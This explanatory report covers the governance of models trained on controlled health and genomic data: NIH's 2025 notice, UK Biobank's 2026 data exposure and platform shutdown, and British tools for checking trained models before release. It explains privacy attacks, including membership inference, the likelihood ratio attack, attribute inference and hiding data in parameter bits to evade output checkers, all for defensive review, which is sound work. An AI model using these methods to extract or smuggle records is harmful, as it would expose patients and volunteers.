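On March 28, 2025, NIH issued notice NOT-OD-25-081, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*. It classifies generative models developed by approved users of controlled-access data, including the models' parameters, as data derivatives. Researchers may keep developing such models if NIH has approved the use. They may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep them after the project closes, though they can ask to renew an expiring project to keep using the model. NIH also reminded researchers that entering controlled-access data into a public AI tool violates their data use agreement.

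NIH reasoned that a trained model might disclose the data and the agreement forbids passing the data on, so sharing or keeping the model violates the agreement. It expanded on this two months later in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), warning that generative models may memorise and leak their training data. NIH described the rule as a temporary pause and asked how serious the leakage was, which techniques could reduce it, and what else might protect the data. It took comments until July 16, 2025.

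NIH did not claim that anyone had extracted a participant's genome from a model. The five pieces of research it cited as examples deal with language models or with privacy methods in health care and biomedicine generally. Work on genomic models raises similar concerns, mostly in cautious terms. *Transformer models in genomics*, a 2026 review, warns that such models may memorise stretches of individuals' DNA and that an attacker may be able to recover fragments. *Regulating genome language models* describes an imaginary consortium that releases its weights, which an outsider then probes to identify participants. This work gives reasons to test a model before releasing it, but does not show how often a release would expose anyone.

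As of August 2026 the notice was still in place, about 17 months into the temporary pause, and NIH does not appear to have published the promised guidance. A draft data policy that NIH (2025) released for comment in December 2025 lists genomic summary results among the data that typically should not be controlled, but its proposals do not cover generative models.

NIH therefore applies opposite rules to two kinds of estimates. The estimated effects of 500,000 markers on heart disease are the coefficients of many small regressions, and for most studies anyone may download them. The parameters of a generative model trained on the same people must stay with approved users, even if the model is small. There is good reason to be more careful with the model, since Visscher and Hill could calculate how much frequencies reveal, whereas the amount a neural network has memorised can't be calculated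 from the number of parameters and participants. But the notice makes no exception for a model whose developer has limited the leakage, for instance with differential privacy.

### One rule for every model, or a test of each

NIH's rule is attractive because nobody has to judge whether a model leaks data. An approved user needs to know only whether the model is generative and whether she trained it on controlled-access genomes. She cannot justify releasing a leaky model by choosing a weak test, and NIH doesn't need staff who can attack neural networks. The rule would also still work if someone later invented a better attack. This matters because geneticists had already published allele frequencies when Homer and colleagues undermined the assumption that doing so was safe, and no one could recall the copies.

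The rule is meant to stop leaks, but it also makes research harder. Other scientists need their own approval to check a published result on the original model, and the team that built the model has to delete it or keep renewing the project. *Transformer models in genomics* regards open release as a condition for using such models in medicine, because independent groups need the weights and code to audit them. The rule denies that access to most of the people who might find a leak.

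The published objections closest to this point are in comments on the December 2025 draft, not on the AI notice itself. AMIA (2026), the American Medical Informatics Association, asked NIH to use a flexible, risk-based framework instead of rigid data categories. It also urged NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development within controlled-access environments. That would ease the problem for approved researchers without making any model public.

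Under the alternative, a reviewer would test each model, for example by membership inference, and release those that leak little. *Regulating genome language models* proposes something similar, combining a certificate for each model with technical protections. Researchers are already developing such tests for genomes. *Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models* (2025) suggests evaluating increasingly large versions of a small language model to learn how size affects privacy and usefulness, which a reviewer would need to know before setting a pass mark. A pass would mean only that the attacks tried so far had failed. Several models trained on the same people's data might also reveal more together than any one alone, as sets of frequencies do, so testing them one by one could repeat the checker's mistake with the half million markers.

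Some developers test a model for memorisation and also withhold it. *HELICS* (2026) looked for signs that its system for generating artificial genomes had memorised real people or produced near-copies of them. It still did not release the trained model and published only aggregate results and figures.

NIH's rule would be easy to adapt to restricted weights. A developer could allow fine-tuned weights to be shared with anyone approved for the base model, but only with them, and no reviewer would have to measure how much of the base model the weights contain. Since fine-tuned weights contain nearly all of the base model, the rule suits them better than it suits a small genomic model that may not have memorised anyone's data. The rule works badly for generated data, because if every answer from a restricted model counted as a derivative, a user could not publish a paragraph the model had written.

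Enforcement would be weaker than in a secure environment with an airlock. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* questions whether anyone can enforce the limits in data use agreements, and whether temporarily suspending a user's access deters misuse. It points out that repositories often lack the staff and legal tools to monitor users. A researcher who keeps a forbidden copy of a model on a laptop would be hard to catch.

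NIH already allows one arrangement in which outsiders benefit from controlled genomes without receiving them. Geneticists often measure only some of a person's markers and fill in the rest by comparison with a panel of complete genomes, a method called imputation. On the TOPMed server, run for NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, a researcher uploads participants' genotypes and gets back an encrypted file with the gaps filled. The server deletes the data after seven days, and the panel never leaves the server. Like other query services, it can leak information through its answers, so the operators take measures against known attacks. NIH does not currently let approved users build such servers. In the December 2025 draft, it asked whether to allow them if the operators protect the underlying genomes from disclosure and from attacks specific to imputation, meet NIH's security standards,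 and have NIH or another federal agency fund or run the server.

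## UK Biobank before and after its 2026 data exposure

UK Biobank, a British charity, holds health records, genomes, scans and questionnaire answers from 500,000 volunteers. Like NIH, it relied for years on signed agreements to control what researchers did with the data. From 2024 it also required most researchers to work on its own platform and download only summary results, but nobody checked the files they downloaded. In April 2026 it learned that people on a Chinese shopping site were offering volunteers' records for sale.

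### A rule without a reviewer

UK Biobank (2026), the report of an oversight committee that the charity's board set up after the exposure, describes how access to the data changed. When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, they downloaded de-identified records to their own computers. Their institutions signed a Material Transfer Agreement, promising to keep the data secure and delete them when the project ended, normally after three years. In 2021 the charity gave all researchers access to the Research Analysis Platform, a cloud service where they could work on whole genomes, which were too large to send out. Most other data stayed downloadable until mid-2024, when UK Biobank made the platform the default for all data.

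The rule that followed, set out in UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions*, allows researchers to download only summary results, such as aggregated statistics and graphs. They may not download data about individuals, including any variables they have created on the platform. UK Biobank enforced part of this rule through software by marking every data file it supplied as non-downloadable, and in August 2024 its contractor did the same in thousands of existing project workspaces.

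But the software blocked only particular files, so data copied into a new file could still be downloaded. For example, a researcher could open a supplied table of 500,000 people, keep 30 of its columns and save them under a new name. The platform would treat the new file as her own work, which she had to be able to download because journals want to see results. The committee believes that the people behind the listings similarly modified the data before exporting them.

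Nobody at UK Biobank would have opened such a file, because the platform had no airlock. The charity said it followed the Five Safes, but under "safe outputs" it listed a review of researchers' publications. Staff compared each paper with the approved project and its authors with the registered researchers. This review took place after the files had left the platform, and it could not catch a file that nobody wrote a paper about. The company that ran the platform monitored it for unusual downloads but could report them only afterwards. *Annex 4*, a critique by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, had described the platform as a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking".

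Even a crude check would probably have caught the largest file, if it left in one piece. One of the listings described records on all 500,000 volunteers, and no summary table has 500,000 rows, so a program that counted rows or a person who looked for a few seconds would have flagged it. The people involved didn't need to disguise anything, but a determined thief could have split the file into small pieces or disguised the rows as something else. Ritchie's doubt that a checker could detect deliberate fraud applies here too.

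### What was for sale, and where it came from

On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. The great majority offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three appeared to offer records on individual volunteers.

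The government learned of this on April 20. Three days later Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, told MPs that the records contained no names, addresses or contact details, and that UK Biobank had revoked the access of the research institutions it had identified as the source. In the Lords debate that followed, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), Lord Reid, a Labour peer who works in cyber security, said the exposure had not been a cyber attack.

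The sources were therefore approved institutions, but in two of the three cases the person who took the data was not an approved researcher. At the Second Xiangya Hospital, the lead researcher said, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank had vetted the account holders and bound their institutions by contract, but neither safeguard covered other people using those accounts. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes that custodians need to keep monitoring people after approving their access. A developer who gives approved users access to restricted weights would have the same problem with shared logins.

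The third case remains unexplained. A screenshot in the listing contained identifiers from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The lead researcher there contacted the seller for more information, and the dataset that emerged belonged to a different project, at the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. The UK Biobank committee acknowledges that its account of all three cases depends heavily on statements from the institutions, which it had little opportunity to verify.

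Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data from them. But a firm working for the charity obtained an extract from one of the sellers, so the data was available to someone who asked. The charity's own monitoring had missed all the listings. It learned of them only through the tip-off, and an independent risk expert who advised the committee thought the charity might otherwise never have known.

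UK Biobank was fairly good at tracing leaks after they happened. It could compare leaked records with its own systems to work out which project had received them, in one case using only a screenshot of pseudonymous identifiers. However, it could not conclusively link a sample from a fourth suspected leak to any project. A developer could use a similar method by giving each approved user a slightly different version of the weights, though fine-tuning might blur the differences. Tracing a leak helps to punish the people responsible and may deter others.

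### Copies already outside

The airlock that UK Biobank is now building can't control data that researchers have already downloaded. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had downloaded volunteers' records with the charity's permission. About 1,200 of those projects were still running in April 2026. About 700 institutions with expired contracts had not confirmed that they had deleted the data.

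Journals often ask researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers accidentally uploaded their copies of the data with it to the code-sharing site GitHub. GeekWeek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne*, a Polish account of a *Guardian* investigation, describes one such file with hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people. With one volunteer's consent, the journalists found that person's entry in a dataset using only their month and year of birth and knowledge of one major operation. UK Biobank sent about 80 legal takedown requests between July and December 2025, but some of the material remained available in other archives for a long time.

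PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean for the Health Data Research Service* attributes neither the GitHub exposures nor the Alibaba listings to malicious intent. This seems right for GitHub, but it is hard to accept for someone who borrowed a colleague's login and then advertised the data. An airlock would help with both problems. Careless researchers can't upload records by mistake if the records have never been on their own computers, so the platform provides most of the protection against carelessness. Stopping a dishonest researcher requires someone to inspect the file before it leaves the platform.

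Researchers could also request an exemption from the 2024 rule to keep working outside the platform if the platform cost too much or lacked the necessary software or computing power, such as graphics processors. People who train large models tend to need graphics processors, so they were among the likelier applicants. About 200 institutions had exemptions, most lasting until the end of 2026, but no exemption covered whole genomes. By May 2026 the charity had stopped accepting requests, according to UK Biobank's *Applying for a data access exemption*.

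### The shutdown and the review

On April 23, at the government's request, UK Biobank closed the whole platform. It emailed 28,582 researchers and cut off analyses still running. Without an airlock, it could not stop suspicious files while letting ordinary ones through, so everyone lost access. Researchers wrote in about missed thesis deadlines and conference submissions. UK Biobank first told them it expected to reopen in early May.

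The oversight committee delivered its nine recommendations on June 1, and the board accepted them all. Most relevant here, the committee recommended that UK Biobank build an airlock, run by people at first and automated later, to stop anyone downloading records on individuals. It also recommended that UK Biobank have old downloads deleted and audit the deletions, review how it approves researchers, set up its own security team, and commission research into how easily someone could re-identify a volunteer. The other recommendations covered outside security advice, the board's appetite for risk, and faster warnings to the board and to volunteers.

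All five members of the investigating committee already sat on UK Biobank's own committees, and one chaired the committee that approves applications for data. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with scientists' comments, called the investigation comprehensive and praised it for going beyond the immediate failure. medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* points out that the committee interviewed seven executives and two volunteers in one day and published no analysis of how many people had used the download function or which data they had downloaded.

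That last omission matters most for judging how well a written rule works, because three listings that came to light through a tip-off can't show how often researchers broke the rule. Almost everyone may have obeyed it, with the few exceptions happening to be caught, or many people may have taken records away and never advertised them. UK Biobank had begun to review the platform's logs back to mid-2024, which might settle the question, although the committee warned that the logs may be incomplete. With an airlock, UK Biobank would also have had copies of the files, or at least a record of what each one contained.

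### Reopening in stages

In the notice *UKB-RAP*, the charity's chief executive promised a phased reopening from September (Collins, 2026). At first, researchers could analyse data but not download results. Later in 2026, staff would start checking files by hand, "with only limited capacity". By early 2027, an automated system should let researchers download all their results. Every project would get six extra months to make up for the closure.

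UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists the conditions for reopening the platform. Outside experts had to confirm that it was secure, that data could leave only through the airlock, and that similar controls applied to uploads from untrusted sources. The public bodies that supply health records had to approve. Each project and institution also had to be up to date with its obligations, which according to Collins include training, annual reports and the deletion of old data. This last condition gives the charity leverage over copies it can't reach, because institutions must account for them before using the platform again.

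The platform had not reopened by the end of September. On October 22 Collins announced that an independent security firm had approved the platform and that the charity was waiting for permission from the government and the health data controllers, as Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in November. SC Media lists further controls, including two-factor login and a timeout after 15 minutes without activity. Two-factor login makes a borrowed password less useful unless the colleague who lends it also shares the code. Some researchers remained barred because they had not removed volunteers' data from their private code repositories.

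By late November the dataset seemed close to reopening or already reopening. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), posted on November 26, refers to "the dataset reopening" and invites users to a December 16 session about what they can take off the platform. UK Biobank does not appear to have published a list of permitted file types, a size limit, the number of checkers or a turnaround time.

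The Department of Health and Social Care had meanwhile published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) on July 2. It sets out how the government expects government-funded holders of genomic data to decide who gets access, provide that access, and assess applications from abroad. According to BioNews, the guidance centres on the Five Safes. UK Biobank already claimed to follow that framework before April, so the guidance will help only if custodians apply "safe outputs" to the files that leave the secure environment as well as to published papers.

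### Letting software decide

UK Biobank had planned an automated airlock before the exposure. In 2025 it agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, that records from family doctors would not go onto the platform until outputs were checked. Meanwhile, researchers continued to download files derived from hospital diagnoses without such checks.

The charity estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. If two checkers each spent half an hour on every file, and each worked 1,600 hours a year, 80 people could clear 128,000 files a year. That is between four and five files for each researcher who received the April email, fewer than a geneticist can easily produce in a week.

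The automated system consists of the airlock and an AI "decision engine", which examines each file and decides whether it can leave the platform. The engine should reduce the number of files people need to review. The UK Biobank committee gives its date as early 2027 in the summary and April to June 2027 in the detailed timetable. NHS England could then assess the platform for accreditation as a secure data environment by the end of 2027.

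UK Biobank expects the engine to be more reliable and consistent than people, but it said so before anyone had built the engine, and no published error rates support the claim. Critics have focused on the missing airlock and on gaps in the review, and have said little about using AI for the checks. But unlike the SACRO software, an engine that receives only the finished file must infer from its contents how many people are behind each cell of a table. A researcher might also keep submitting new versions until one passes, unless the system tracks refusals.

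The engine should be best at recognising a table with one row per person, which seems to be what leaked in April. It will be worse at recognising a risky trained model, because nothing in a file of weights looks like a patient record, even if someone could use the model to recover one. The committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that people could prompt a model trained on volunteers' records to reproduce them, and it wants UK Biobank to speed up its work on this risk.

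### When a model counts as the data

UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* sets the terms for models trained on volunteers' records. The researcher owns the model's architecture, meaning its design and the code that runs it, and may license it to anyone. She also owns the parameters, but she must return them to UK Biobank, which can pass them to other approved researchers. UK Biobank expects her to describe the parameters in her publication but does not ask her to include them.

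She may also give the trained model to outsiders, on terms she thinks reasonable, unless it could do one of the following:

- retrieve all or part of the actual records on individuals
- generate equivalent records, whether real or synthetic
- otherwise give its user something comparable to working with the records.

If it could, UK Biobank treats sharing the model as giving direct access to the data, which the contract forbids. The model's outputs must also meet the charity's minimum numbers for published results.

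A heart disease calculator with 20 coefficients takes inputs such as age and blood pressure and returns a percentage. It can't produce a patient record, so the researcher may share it. A model that writes medical histories for imaginary patients is much more likely to fail the output check, because its output has the same form as the real records.

The UK Biobank test is more discriminating than NIH's blanket rule on generative models because it depends on what the recipient could do with the model. A developer could adapt it to restricted weights by treating a derived artifact as access to the base model if the artifact let someone do much the same things. A distilled model might then count, but an adapter sent to someone without the base model would not.

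The policy's weakness is that the researcher applies the test herself. The policy requires her to determine whether her model could reproduce records, but it doesn't specify an attack to try or a result that would count as a pass. It also doesn't provide for anyone to review her answer before the model leaves. She may have good reasons to want to share the model, such as a journal's requirements or a commercial partner. Until the airlock opens, the policy, like the download rule, sets a sensible standard but relies on researchers to apply it to themselves.

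### Delphi-2M and its invented patients

The standard can be hard to apply to a model such as Delphi-2M. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues trained it on the records of about 400,000 UK Biobank volunteers (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, *Nature*, 2025). From a person's diagnoses so far and their age at each, it estimates which disease is likely to come next and when, much as a language model predicts the next word in a sentence. By repeating this step, it can generate the rest of a person's medical history, or the history of a person who never existed. The team also tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its parameters.

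Under UK Biobank's policy, the team could give the architecture and code to anyone. It had to return the parameters to UK Biobank, which could share them with other approved researchers. Whether the team could release the trained model to the public depends on the second condition. Read literally, that condition forbids release, because the model generates synthetic records on individuals. A more lenient reader could argue that invented histories are too poor a substitute for real ones to count as "equivalent".

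The team's own results make that argument harder to defend. They trained a second model entirely on synthetic histories generated by Delphi-2M, and it predicted disease almost as well as the original. This helps scientists who can't access the records, but the more useful the synthetic histories are for research, the stronger the case for calling them equivalent to the data.

The policy also has a gap that leaves out the second model. It covers models trained wholly or partly on volunteers' records, and the second model was trained only on records of invented patients. Using invented patients probably removes much of the information that could identify someone, but it is not guaranteed to remove all of it. If the first model had memorised a volunteer's sequence of six rare diagnoses at particular ages, it might reproduce that sequence as the history of an "invented" patient, and the second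 model could then learn it.

A minimum count of ten would not help a checker assess these synthetic histories, because each row describes one imaginary person. The checker would have to compare them with the real histories and look for exact or near copies, particularly of unusual sequences. A checker could do this on the platform, where both sets of records are available, but an outsider with only the synthetic file could not.

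## Trained models leaving British research environments

UK Biobank leaves it to researchers to judge whether a trained model could reproduce volunteers' records. *Disclosure control of machine learning models* (2023) reports that few other British secure environments supported training models, partly because staff had no practical guidance on what could leave. Where researchers could train a model, they generally couldn't take it out. This protects patients, but it also prevents doctors from using the model and other scientists from checking the results published about it. A group based mainly at the universities of Dundee and the West of England has spent several years developing tests that staff could run on a model at the airlock.

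### Why a checker can't read a model

A very large statistical model might have a hundred or more coefficients, whereas a machine learning model can have millions of parameters, usually in a binary file that people can't read. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues) concludes that only a computer can assess such a file. If a checker converted it to text and spent one second on each of a million parameters, they would need about 278 hours, or seven working weeks, and would probably learn nothing. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model isn't safe just because a checker sees nothing disclosive in it.

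A trained model can carry a higher disclosure risk than a regression, which checkers release with little scrutiny. Both summarise many people, and adding one more person changes all the estimates, which makes differencing difficult. But the economist who studied school exclusion wanted to know how it affects earnings in general, while a hospital that trains a model on its admissions wants to know whether a particular patient will return within a month. A model with enough parameters can fit the unusual patients in its training data, which makes them the easiest to find.

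Some models contain the training records themselves. A nearest-neighbour model predicts whether a patient will return by finding, say, the five most similar past patients and checking whether most of them returned. It needs their records to do this, so the file includes them. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups, keeps the records that lie closest to the boundary. Ritchie and colleagues warn that researchers may not realise this, and that checkers can't always tell the records from the other numbers. A researcher could therefore unknowingly submit patients' records for release, and a checker could approve them.

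A dishonest researcher also has more to gain from hiding data in a model than in a table. Ritchie and colleagues consider the incentive to hide data in tables virtually nil. But a scan or a genome is valuable as a whole, and a large model has ample room to hide one. In a model with 100 million parameters of 32 bits each, someone could overwrite the last eight bits of every parameter and hardly change the model's predictions. That would make room for 100 megabytes, or 200 bytes on each of UK Biobank's 500,000 volunteers. Basic checks exist for data hidden in a spreadsheet, but Ritchie and colleagues know of no clear method for models. Checking models therefore relies more on the assumption that researchers are honest than checking tables does.

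### GRAIMATTER and its successors

*A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) cites an interview study of British secure environments that found a shortage of expertise and tools for checking models. GRAIMATTER, a DARE UK project, tried to supply the missing guidance in 2022. It consulted staff from many secure environments and held five workshops with members of the public.

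DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) advises secure environments to employ or train experts in machine learning and to attack each model before releasing it. Staff should withhold some of the data from the researcher, so that they can compare people in the training set with people outside it. They should also keep a snapshot of the software that produced the model, so that an auditor can reproduce the model. This would help detect data hidden in the model file after training, because the altered file wouldn't match the reproduced one. But large models often come out slightly different each time they are trained, and a dishonest researcher could hide the data through the training code.

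The report separates controls on what a model contains from controls on how people can query it after release. It recommends contracts for the second kind, because the secure environment can't limit queries once someone else is running the model. It also advises secure environments to charge for the extra work. Output checkers have long managed with general knowledge of statistics, so checking models considerably changes who does the job and what it costs.

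SACRO-ML, free software for assessing trained models, also began in GRAIMATTER. It is the counterpart of the SACRO tools that Preen and colleagues built for tables and regressions. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes two parts of the software. One warns researchers while they are building a model, and the other attacks the finished model and writes a report for the checkers.

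### Settings checked before training

Suppose a researcher trains a decision tree to predict which intensive care patients will die. The tree sorts patients with a series of questions, such as whether they are over 70 and whether they are on a ventilator, until each patient reaches an end point called a leaf. A new patient's predicted risk of death is the share of training patients in the same leaf who died. A leaf therefore works like a cell in a table of deaths. If it holds only one training patient, the tree contains that patient's outcome.

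The researcher chooses how many questions deep the tree may go and the minimum number of patients in each leaf. The default minimum is one patient in scikit-learn, the Python package that SACRO-ML builds on, and SACRO-ML warns her if she keeps it. The staff of the secure environment set limits, based on how much risk they accept, in a file that she can read but not change. If she alters a setting after training and doesn't retrain the model, the software detects the mismatch and runs its attacks.

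Preen and Smith trained decision trees, random forests and XGBoost models on six datasets, most of them medical, to find out which settings are risky. A random forest averages many trees, and XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Preen and Smith attacked models trained with about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings, and ranked the results. The ranking was similar across datasets, so they wrote simple rules from one dataset, on 1,776 intensive care patients, and tested them on the other five. One rule flags a decision tree whose settings allow it to go more than seven levels deep, split groups of 15 or fewer records, and end in leaves of seven or fewer.

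On the other datasets, the rules correctly sorted settings into the riskiest fifth or the rest about 91 percent of the time for decision trees, 95 percent for random forests and 94 percent for XGBoost. But a rule that called every setting low risk would have been right 80 percent of the time. Following the rules reduced accuracy only slightly. Preen and Smith measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. On a dataset of deaths in hospital, avoiding the flagged settings lowered the best decision tree's score by 0.0011. For random forests on another dataset, it lowered the model's score by 0.005 and the attack's score by 0.13.

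A researcher can thus avoid a good deal of risk before training a model. The rules only compare settings, though, so a model trained with the safest ones could still leak if the data contain a few very unusual people.

### Structural warnings

After training, staff can inspect the model's structure without attacking it. Preen and Smith adapted three checks from tables and regressions:

- The number of training records should exceed the number of parameters by at least ten, like the degrees of freedom in a regression.
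- Each leaf should contain a minimum number of people, like a table cell. For a model without leaves, the reviewer counts the training records that receive the same prediction.
- No prediction should be nearly certain. A leaf in which all 40 patients survived reveals the outcome of everyone known to be in it, which is class disclosure.

The limit for the last check is the minimum count divided by the number of training records. With a minimum count of ten and 5,000 training records, a tree fails if it gives any patient less than a 0.2 percent chance of either outcome.

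Almost every model that triggered the combined warning also leaked some information under attack, so a structural warning is a good reason to send a model back without running an attack. Many models that triggered no warning leaked too, so the absence of a warning does not justify release.

The check on parameters would stop even the small adapter described at the beginning, which has 65,536 numbers for one table of weights, more than six for each of the hospital's letters. A reviewer who applied this rule strictly would refuse all fine-tuned weights, so to approve any, she would have to rely on testing them with attacks.

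### Guessing a missing value

SACRO-ML's attribute inference test simulates an attacker who has most of a patient's record and wants the rest. Suppose the attacker knows everything about a woman, including that she survived, except whether she smokes. The software enters her record into the model once as a smoker and once as a non-smoker. If the model is clearly more confident with one value, and that confidence is above a set limit, the attack guesses that value. Otherwise it returns "don't know". A guess at a number, such as weight, counts as correct if it is within 10 percent of the true value, a margin statisticians commonly use to protect tables.

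If most patients with certain traits smoke, a good model will predict smoking even for patients with those traits who weren't in its training data, so a correct guess doesn't prove a leak. The software therefore divides the share of training patients for whom the attack succeeds by the share among patients held back from training. If the attack succeeds for 30 percent of the training patients and 20 percent of the others, the ratio is 1.5. Smith and colleagues count any ratio above one as a leak.

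The ratio separates what the model reveals about people in general from what it reveals about those in the data, which a minimum count can't do. But it should be read alongside the two success rates, because rates of 0.2 and 0.1 percent give a ratio of two even though the attack hardly ever works. The software reports each attribute separately so that staff and the researcher can discuss which ones matter, since a ratio of 1.2 for HIV status may be worse than 1.5 for height.

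### The likelihood ratio attack

The last test is the likelihood ratio attack, a form of membership inference that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022. Smith and colleagues chose it to represent the best attacks. It measures how surprising a model's prediction for one person would be if her record had not been in the training data.

Suppose the model gives the woman an 88 percent chance of survival, and she did survive. If her case was easy, any decent model would have predicted this well. The software therefore trains reference models of the same kind, typically 50 to 100, on other samples of the data and compares the predictions of those trained with and without her record. Say they average 90 percent with it and 60 percent without it.

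To compare these figures, the attack can convert each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1. The model's prediction becomes 2.0, the average with her record 2.2, and the average without it 0.4. If both groups of reference models follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = exp{[(2.0 − 0.4)² − (2.0 − 2.2)²] / (2 × 0.5²)} = exp(5.04) ≈ 154

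The prediction is about 150 times as likely if her record was in the training data. Suppose instead that every reference model gives a healthy young patient a 99 percent chance, whether or not it was trained on his record. The ratio would be close to one, and the attack would not flag him. Older attacks that only looked for confident predictions would have flagged him wrongly.

Training 100 small trees takes little compute. For the hospital's letter-writing model, the same test would require fine-tuning a language model 100 times. Testing whether someone's details were in the base model's own training data would require training 100 base models, which no secure environment has the compute to do. Retraining an adapter takes less compute than full fine-tuning, so the test is more practical for adapters.

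Because staff can't control which attacks someone might try after release, SACRO-ML also includes a harsher test. It trains an attack on the model's answers for the same records the researcher used to train and test the model. A real attacker would have to guess at those records, so Smith and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound. The bound covers only what the model's answers reveal, and someone with the weights might find information that the answers don't show. European regulators have also had to consider how much a failed attack proves.

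### Why averages mislead

Suppose an attack flags 2 percent of the people in the training data (members) and 0.1 percent of those outside it. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, is (2 + 99.9) / 2, or about 51 percent. Random guessing would score 50 percent, so a reviewer might conclude that the model is safe.

Among 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, the attack flags 200 members and ten non-members, so about 95 percent of its flags are correct. It misses the other 9,800 members, but the 200 it identifies may well be the patients with the rarest conditions.

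Smith and colleagues criticise research on machine learning privacy for relying on averages. Output checkers would recognise the mistake, because they don't approve a table just because its average cell is large. Smith and colleagues recommend the likelihood ratio attack partly because its inventors count an attack as successful if it reliably exposes even a few people. A reviewer should therefore ask how many members of the training data the attack finds at a very low rate of false alarms, such as one in a thousand.

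As with genomic frequencies, the attack is less useful for searching a large population. If the same 10,000 members were among a million outsiders, only 17 percent of those it flagged would be members.

### What the attacks found in tree-based models

A useless attack will sometimes flag more members than non-members by luck, especially in a small dataset. With equal numbers of each, five random picks will all be members about 3 percent of the time. Preen and Smith therefore calculated how often random guessing would match each result.

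In nearly all combinations, the attack's results could have been luck. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it did significantly better than guessing in only 451 of about 73,600 combinations. At 0.1 percent, it did so in 97. The significance test used a 95 percent confidence level, which lets through up to 5 percent of attacks that are merely guessing, or about 3,700 here, so some of the 451 could be luck as well.

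The other models still seem to leak something about the people an attack ranks as most and least likely to be members, though often not enough for an attacker to name a member with few false alarms. Preen and Smith ranked people by how confident the attack was that they were members, and the top of the list nearly always contained significantly more members than the bottom. When they compared only the top and bottom 0.1 percent, the difference was still significant for more than 55 percent of models without a structural warning and 90 percent of those with one. The small datasets also limit what the stricter measure can detect. One contains 583 people, so a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent is less than one person.

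More data should make membership harder to infer, because each person changes the model less. If three of the five patients in a leaf died, removing one of the three lowers the predicted risk from 60 to 50 percent. If 300 of 500 died, removing one lowers it from 60 to 59.9 percent. Preen and Smith's results are consistent with this. Models without a structural warning could still leak, except in cases involving the strictest measure and the two largest datasets. But the six datasets also differ in other ways, so they can't establish how quickly the risk falls. A larger dataset also doesn't protect everyone equally, since a patient with a very rare disease may still be alone in a leaf.

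All of this evidence comes from models that sort people into two groups using tables of data. Preen and Smith left neural networks for later work, and Ritchie and colleagues set large language models aside as less suited to secure environments. A developer of restricted weights could use the same method, but couldn't tell from these results how often a fine-tuned language model would fail.

### Deciding which models may leave

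The attack results don't by themselves determine whether a model can be released. Preen and Smith note that researchers haven't agreed on a single measure of risk, and Ritchie and colleagues found no agreement on how much risk is acceptable. Machine learning practitioners tend to ask how often an attack succeeds. Data custodians also worry that someone might believe they have identified a patient, because even a mistaken identification can damage public trust.

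RELEASE-AI, a framework from the same group of researchers, is intended to turn the tests into a procedure. *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) describes an early version that groups models by the type of output they produce, as statbarns do for statistics. Staff and the project team first agree which group a model belongs to. If the model stores records, the researcher must either anonymise the training data or make the model available only to trusted users through a query service. For some other groups, staff can estimate the risk only by simulating attacks.

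*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) expands this into 28 statements that cover a project from design to release. Each statement assigns a task to a role, such as the researcher or the operator of the secure environment, and marks it as something that person must, should or could do. The framework also places projects in tiers by how likely an attack is and how severe the leak would be. A model that predicts waiting times and is licensed to a single hospital would presumably rank low on both, while a model trained on records from an HIV clinic that anyone could download would rank high.

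The tiers let a secure environment reserve its few experts' time for the models that need it, and they make explicit a judgement about harm that NIH left to each institution. Crespi-Boixader and colleagues don't report how often two teams would put the same model in the same tier, or whether any released model was later found to leak data. For restricted weights, the same grid could work if severity also covered what someone could do with the model.

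At least one secure environment has written the tests into its rules. Eastern England SDE (2026), one of 11 regional environments for NHS data, requires researchers to document a model's purpose and training before they ask to export it. Checkers then use the SACRO-ML results to decide whether to release the model, send it back for revision, or refuse it because the risk is too high.

The procedure came out of a 14-month pilot with £393,725 of funding. DARE UK's *Early Adopters* says the pilot "safely trained and exported outputs from AI and machine learning models". The wording leaves unclear whether any complete model left, and DARE UK doesn't say how many models were tested or refused. In a report on the pilot, Clarke concludes that the checks fit into real research without disrupting it, but asks for clearer guidance and better introductory material.

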